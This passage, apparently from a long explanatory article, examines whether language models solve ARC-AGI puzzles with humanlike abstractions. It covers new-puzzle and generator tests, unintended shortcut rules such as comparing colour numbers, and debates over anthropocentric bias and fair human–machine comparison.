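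The disagreements could also arise because the model worked on each use in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its program and had to infer the rule again. It may have found a different rule the second time. To test whether a model can follow a rule it has written as a program, researchers could show it that program and ask it to classify pairs by the same rule. The main problem would be inferring the rule reliably if most of the mistakes disappeared, and applying it if they remained.

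### New puzzles and low effort

The ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and programs that solve them are public, so a model could have learned some of the rules in advance. To reduce this risk, Beger and colleagues created P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles with their own generators and verifiers. The results are again percentages averaged over two runs.

| P-ARC | Output grid | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 8 |
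| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 | 2 |

The models rarely passed all five uses on puzzles they hadn't seen, but these puzzles may also be harder. The researchers estimate that the puzzles are between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and some involve completing a sudoku or connecting points by the shortest network, so novelty alone may not explain the lower scores.

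The team showed each puzzle to at least one member other than its designer, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid. Solvers could make several attempts, and the team did not record solving times or run a formal human study. These checks show that the puzzles are solvable but not how often an ordinary person would solve them.

Nobody has measured how often people pass all five uses either, on P-ARC or on ARC-AGI-1, but the Potemkin argument depends on a contrast with people. Someone who solves a puzzle might still overlook a wrong cell in one of five pairs, and many people can't write Python. Without human scores, the 8% result shows that the combined test is hard for models, but not that they fail where people would succeed.

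The results also depend on how much the models reasoned. To limit costs, Beger and colleagues used low reasoning effort, though they let Claude use up to 120,000 tokens. When they turned off Claude's thinking on ARC-AGI-1, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. More effort might raise the other models' scores, and newer models might also do better. On P-ARC, Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4, which may explain part of its lead.

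### Close and broad generators

All these tests depend on which new grids count as examples of the same rule. When Beger and colleagues ran the models' programs on RE-ARC's broader range of grids, accuracy fell to about 3%. They attribute the drop to changes too large for a solver to infer from the demonstrations.

One of their examples is a puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row contains one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. RE-ARC also produces wider grids, where it divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the grey cell. A program that assigns one colour each to the first, second and third cells works on all the original grids. But in a row of nine cells, it would treat a grey cell in third place as being on the right, while RE-ARC's verifier would place it in the left region. The demonstrations don't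 show how to handle rows of nine cells.

Moffitt's results support the view that the 3% mostly reflects a change in the puzzles. He tested programs from BARC, another project that generates ARC puzzles, on 108 of the tasks. The programs gave the right output for every ARC-GEN grid, but passed all of RE-ARC's grids for only four tasks, or 3.7%. So programs that worked perfectly on grids like the originals failed on RE-ARC about as often as the models' programs did.

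Hodel had anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that the true rule behind a task is "not well-defined", and that he aimed for examples most people could solve within three guesses after seeing only the original ones, though he couldn't guarantee that they would.

But new grids that stay close to the demonstrations can preserve the pattern that misled a model. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, the input has three magenta rectangles, some with holes, on a cyan background. The solver must draw a green border around each rectangle and fill the holes with yellow. By default, ARC-GEN changes the positions and sizes of the rectangles but always makes them magenta (6) on cyan (8). A program that looks for "the lower of the two numbers" instead of rectangles would therefore pass on every grid generated with the default settings.

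RE-ARC varies the colours, so it would expose this shortcut whenever the rectangles' colour had the higher number. A program that looks specifically for magenta would also fail, though a person could reasonably think magenta was part of the rule.

Researchers could avoid some of this trade-off by changing one feature at a time. ARC-GEN's generators accept settings for features such as the number, size and colour of objects, so researchers could change only the colours and ask people whether the new pairs still look like the same puzzle. If people agreed, a program that failed on the new pairs would have missed something people infer from the demonstrations. If people did not agree, the new pairs would be a poor test of the original rule.

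## Whether human abstractions are the right standard

A rule that a puzzle's designers didn't intend is not an error if it fits the demonstrations, and Beger and colleagues don't treat it as one. It is disputed what such a rule shows about a model's abilities. Three claims are easily confused: that the model's rule is not the one people would use, that the rule would fail on other grids, and that the model doesn't understand the concept. Each needs its own evidence, because a rule can be quite different from a person's and still never fail.

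### Two rules that people would not state

One way to tell whether a cell is outside a closed outline is to look for a path from the cell to the edge of the grid that moves up, down, left or right and never crosses the outline. Few people would describe "outside" like this, but the rule works for every closed outline, whatever its shape, size or colour. In this made-up grid, a green outline (3) bends into a U, and there are two magenta cells (6):

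```
3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 6 3 6 3 0 3
3 0 3 3 3 0 3
3 0 0 0 0 0 3
3 3 3 3 3 3 3
```

Both magenta cells have green on their left and right, and both lie within the outline's enclosing rectangle. But the one in the middle column is outside the outline, because a path leads from it through the gap above to the edge, while the other is shut in. If the outline were a long spiral, people would have to trace a path too to tell whether a cell was inside.

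Gemini's rule for an "inside and outside" puzzle came close to this. It failed on solid magenta blocks because it let the path run only through black cells. The rule would be general if the path could also cross magenta cells. The annotators might still have classed the repaired rule as unintended, or might have accepted it as they accepted o3's index formula for the middle of a strip.

A rule that picks the colour with the largest number cannot be repaired this way, because renumbering the colours doesn't change the puzzle. A random renumbering changes the rule's choice half the time when it chooses between two colours and two times in three when it chooses among three, so the rule gives different answers to the same puzzle.

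### What a high ARC score shows

One argument for the human standard is based on ARC's purpose. Chollet built the puzzles on human priors and wanted them to measure a humanlike form of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. A score that depends on the order of the digits doesn't measure that, even if every grid is right.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't count against every unintended rule. Chollet's priors limit what a solver may know at the start but leave open how it solves the puzzle. The order of the colour numbers is not on his list, so a solver that uses it has information the puzzle was meant to exclude. The path rule needs only contact and the difference between inside and outside, which are on the list. It would be a fair solution on Chollet's terms, even though people would describe the rule differently.

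In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the day after OpenAI announced o3, Mitchell (2024) drew further conditions from Chollet's original paper: solvers should need little or no training on the puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and preferably modest computing power. On its high setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task and submitted the most frequent answer, at an estimated cost of several thousand dollars per task. Mitchell was more concerned about whether o3's abstractions would generalise, which she considers a major purpose of abstraction. She gave the example of a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action to take for which pixels, without any concept of a paddle.

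Chollet drew a more positive conclusion from the same score. He credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But he has also said that ARC is not an acid test for artificial general intelligence, and in 2025 he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible (also quoted by Willison). In his view, failing it indicates an almost complete inability to adapt, while passing it shows some ability. These statements are about adapting to new problems, so they could be true of a model whose rules are unlike people's.

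ARC Prize has since become more critical of how models reach their answers. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of leading models remains limited by "knowledge coverage", meaning what the models already know about a field. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the games of ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026). One failure it identified was a "wrong level of abstraction". The models kept explaining unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and chose their moves accordingly.

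Those are human concepts, and some people in an earlier study also mentioned Tetris when describing ARC puzzles. A concept can be familiar to people and still be the wrong one for the problem. But ARC Prize was explaining failures, while Beger and colleagues looked for poor rules behind correct answers. Neither Chollet nor ARC Prize seems to have replied to Beger and colleagues' findings.

### The charge of bias

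In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024; journal version 2026), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf warn against judging models by human standards without a good reason. Their definition of competence, which doesn't mention human methods, is a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf call one form of the bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means treating any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality. They care about whether the method itself is general. Suppose a model has learned a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. It can add because its method works for new numbers, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums can't, because it has no way to deal with a sum it hasn't stored.

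This criticism applies only partly to Beger and colleagues. They conclude that models rely more often than people on "less generalizable features or patterns", and they explain why several of these rules would not generalize. The density rule, for example, fails when density no longer corresponds to depth. But they did not test every unintended rule on new grids, and assuming that a rule would fail just because it is unintended is the mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe.

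The other form of bias, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model that fails a task must lack the ability being tested. Beger and colleagues avoid it when they credit a model for describing the intended rule even though its grid is wrong. Their method may still introduce this bias, because putting a rule into words is a separate task, and a model might use a good abstraction but describe it badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar problem in a study by Hu and Frank, which tested language models on sentence pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when the researchers asked them which sentence was better.

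Millière and Rathkopf also discuss how two methods can interfere with each other inside one model. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) can learn a general method while memorised answers still affect their output. Something similar might explain why o3 outputs the intended rule for a puzzle in one run and an unintended rule in the next, but this is speculation.

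An older dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails for an unrelated reason. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged version requires counting positions, which these models couldn't do reliably without running code. This defence is less convincing for ConceptARC, where running Python didn't consistently change the share of o3's correct grids that came without an intended rule.

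One could defend a human standard by arguing that human thinking is the only undisputed example of the abilities in question, and that language models learn from human data. Millière and Rathkopf accept what people can do as a starting point when looking for these abilities in machines, but not as a set of conditions that a machine must meet. They also set aside whether developers should make models humanlike. Their argument therefore applies more to claims about abstract reasoning in general than to the claim that a model reasons as people do.

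Others question more broadly whether AI should be judged by human standards. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of benchmarks made for humans among the assumptions that may hold research back. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, and that no single scale can capture this mixture. If so, we can infer less about a model's other abilities from a high score than we could about a person's from the same score.

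### Fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should allow for the different constraints on people and machines before concluding that their abilities differ. He describes three ways to do so, each based on an experiment with images.

One approach is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a cat as a dog. When researchers looked for changes that would fool classifiers that processed images through a model of the human retina, the altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

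Researchers can also test people under a machine's constraints. Some classifiers confidently give meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle". These classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from the same list agreed with them more often than expected by chance.

A fair comparison of people and machines sometimes needs different test material for each. People recognise a cropped photograph until the crop shrinks to a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Classifiers seemed to get worse only gradually when researchers tested them on crops chosen to suit people. With crops chosen for the machine, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

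The ConceptARC comparison doesn't meet this standard, since people saw pictures while the best-scoring models read digits. Giving people the digits would impose the models' limitation on them, and replacing the digits with symbols removes information from the models' input that people never had. Firestone's third approach is harder to apply. Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that are easy for people. Puzzles chosen to suit models could reveal abstractions that the existing ones don't, but they would no longer test whether models share human concepts.

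Firestone expects some differences to remain. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. None of the constraints he considered could explain this, so he took it as a real difference in ability. Those were older networks, but models still struggle with sameness. On Mondorf and colleagues' new puzzles, "same and different" is among the three hardest of the 16 concepts for seven of the eight language models. But these puzzles also require the solver to draw a full grid, so the concept may not be what makes them difficult.

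### Asking for a human rule

The instructions are another constraint. A prompt could tell the model to approach the puzzle as a person would, by looking for objects and their relations. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might produce better results, but no published study seems to have tested this kind of prompt on ConceptARC.

Related work makes the idea plausible by describing two cases in which a model's usual behaviour was a poor guide to what it could do. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at complicated nested sentences after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models didn't get. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Firestone gives the example of image classifiers, many of which go by texture and so label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. They learn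 to go by shape if texture doesn't help them classify their training images.

A test would have to check the grids as well as the rules. If a humanlike prompt led to more intended rules, and the models' answers also stopped depending on how the colours were numbered, then the abstractions were already available to the models, but the original prompt hadn't elicited them. If only the wording of the rules changed, the models would just have learned how to describe their answers. Even if the prompt clearly succeeded, the models would still differ from most people, who look for objects without being told to.

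### The complaint that critics explain away every success

Some defenders of AI models complain that sceptics can't be proved wrong, because they take a failed test as proof that the model can't reason and call a passed test a shortcut. The complaint would be justified if no result could count in a model's favour.

The ConceptARC results changed the estimate in both directions. With images, all three models did better when rules counted than when only grids did. The worry about shortcuts also predates o3's success. Chollet raised it in 2019, and ConceptARC dates from 2023.

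Mitchell answers that psychologists treat babies and animals the same way. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original lead author disputed this, but a 2024 study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

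This is a good reason to look for other explanations, provided that researchers examine adults equally closely. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". Beger and colleagues partly guard against this by using real people's explanations, which include some unintended rules. But in their figure for people, they count unclear explanations in people's favour, which a sceptic might not do for a model.

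### When the reason behind an answer matters

Beger and colleagues also argue for human abstractions on practical grounds, because people need to understand the systems they work with and predict how those systems will behave in new situations. They make an exception for work such as finding new patterns in protein sequences, where reasoning unlike a human's can be an advantage.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Mitchell says that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, seems to work although nobody knows which statistical associations it uses. But she says people generally want "the right answer for the right reason" because they need to be able to trust AI systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that it is more productive to discuss what models can do. But he also says that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would",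 which is a claim about how the model works that correct answers alone can't establish.

How a model reached an answer matters less when somebody can check it. A mathematical proof is valid however its author found it. But suppose someone reformats three rows of a spreadsheet and asks a model to do the same to ten thousand more. They can't check every row, so they need to know which rule the model inferred. An unfamiliar rule would be acceptable if it were general and they could understand it. This practical argument supports requiring rules that people can understand and test, which is a weaker requirement than requiring rules they would have thought of themselves.

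### The evidence for each claim

The best-supported claim is that models often use different rules from the ones humans intended. When o3 and Gemini produced correct grids, annotators found the intended rule less often than when people did, and the models wrote more about cells and values. We don't know how much of this difference comes from the models reading the grids as digits.

The test grid is a new case, so the results also give fair evidence that unintended rules generalise worse on average. With text and Python, o3's intended rules led to correct grids far more often than its unintended ones. For Claude, 77% of intended rules led to correct grids, against 36% of unintended ones. Puzzle difficulty may explain some of the gap, since models probably use unintended rules more often on hard puzzles. Still, more than half of o3's unintended rules came with the right grid. The path and colour-number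 examples also show that unintended rules vary in how well they generalise.

The claim that models don't understand the concepts has the least support. A model can grasp "inside" and still settle on another rule that fits, just as a student who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually right may also know the subject. Given several attempts, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for most test grids, so it could identify most of the concepts. Models' failures to use one rule in five different ways are some evidence for the claim, but nobody has given people the same five tests.

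A more direct test is to remove the shortcut and see what ability remains. Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face, because he relied on small changes in expression to know when to stop tapping. When Beger and colleagues replaced the colour numbers with symbols, GPT-5.2 kept more than half of its score on both versions of ARC, so most of its success didn't depend on comparing those numbers. But using symbols doesn't remove other shortcuts, such as those based on size or density, so the model could still have used them on some of the puzzles it solved.
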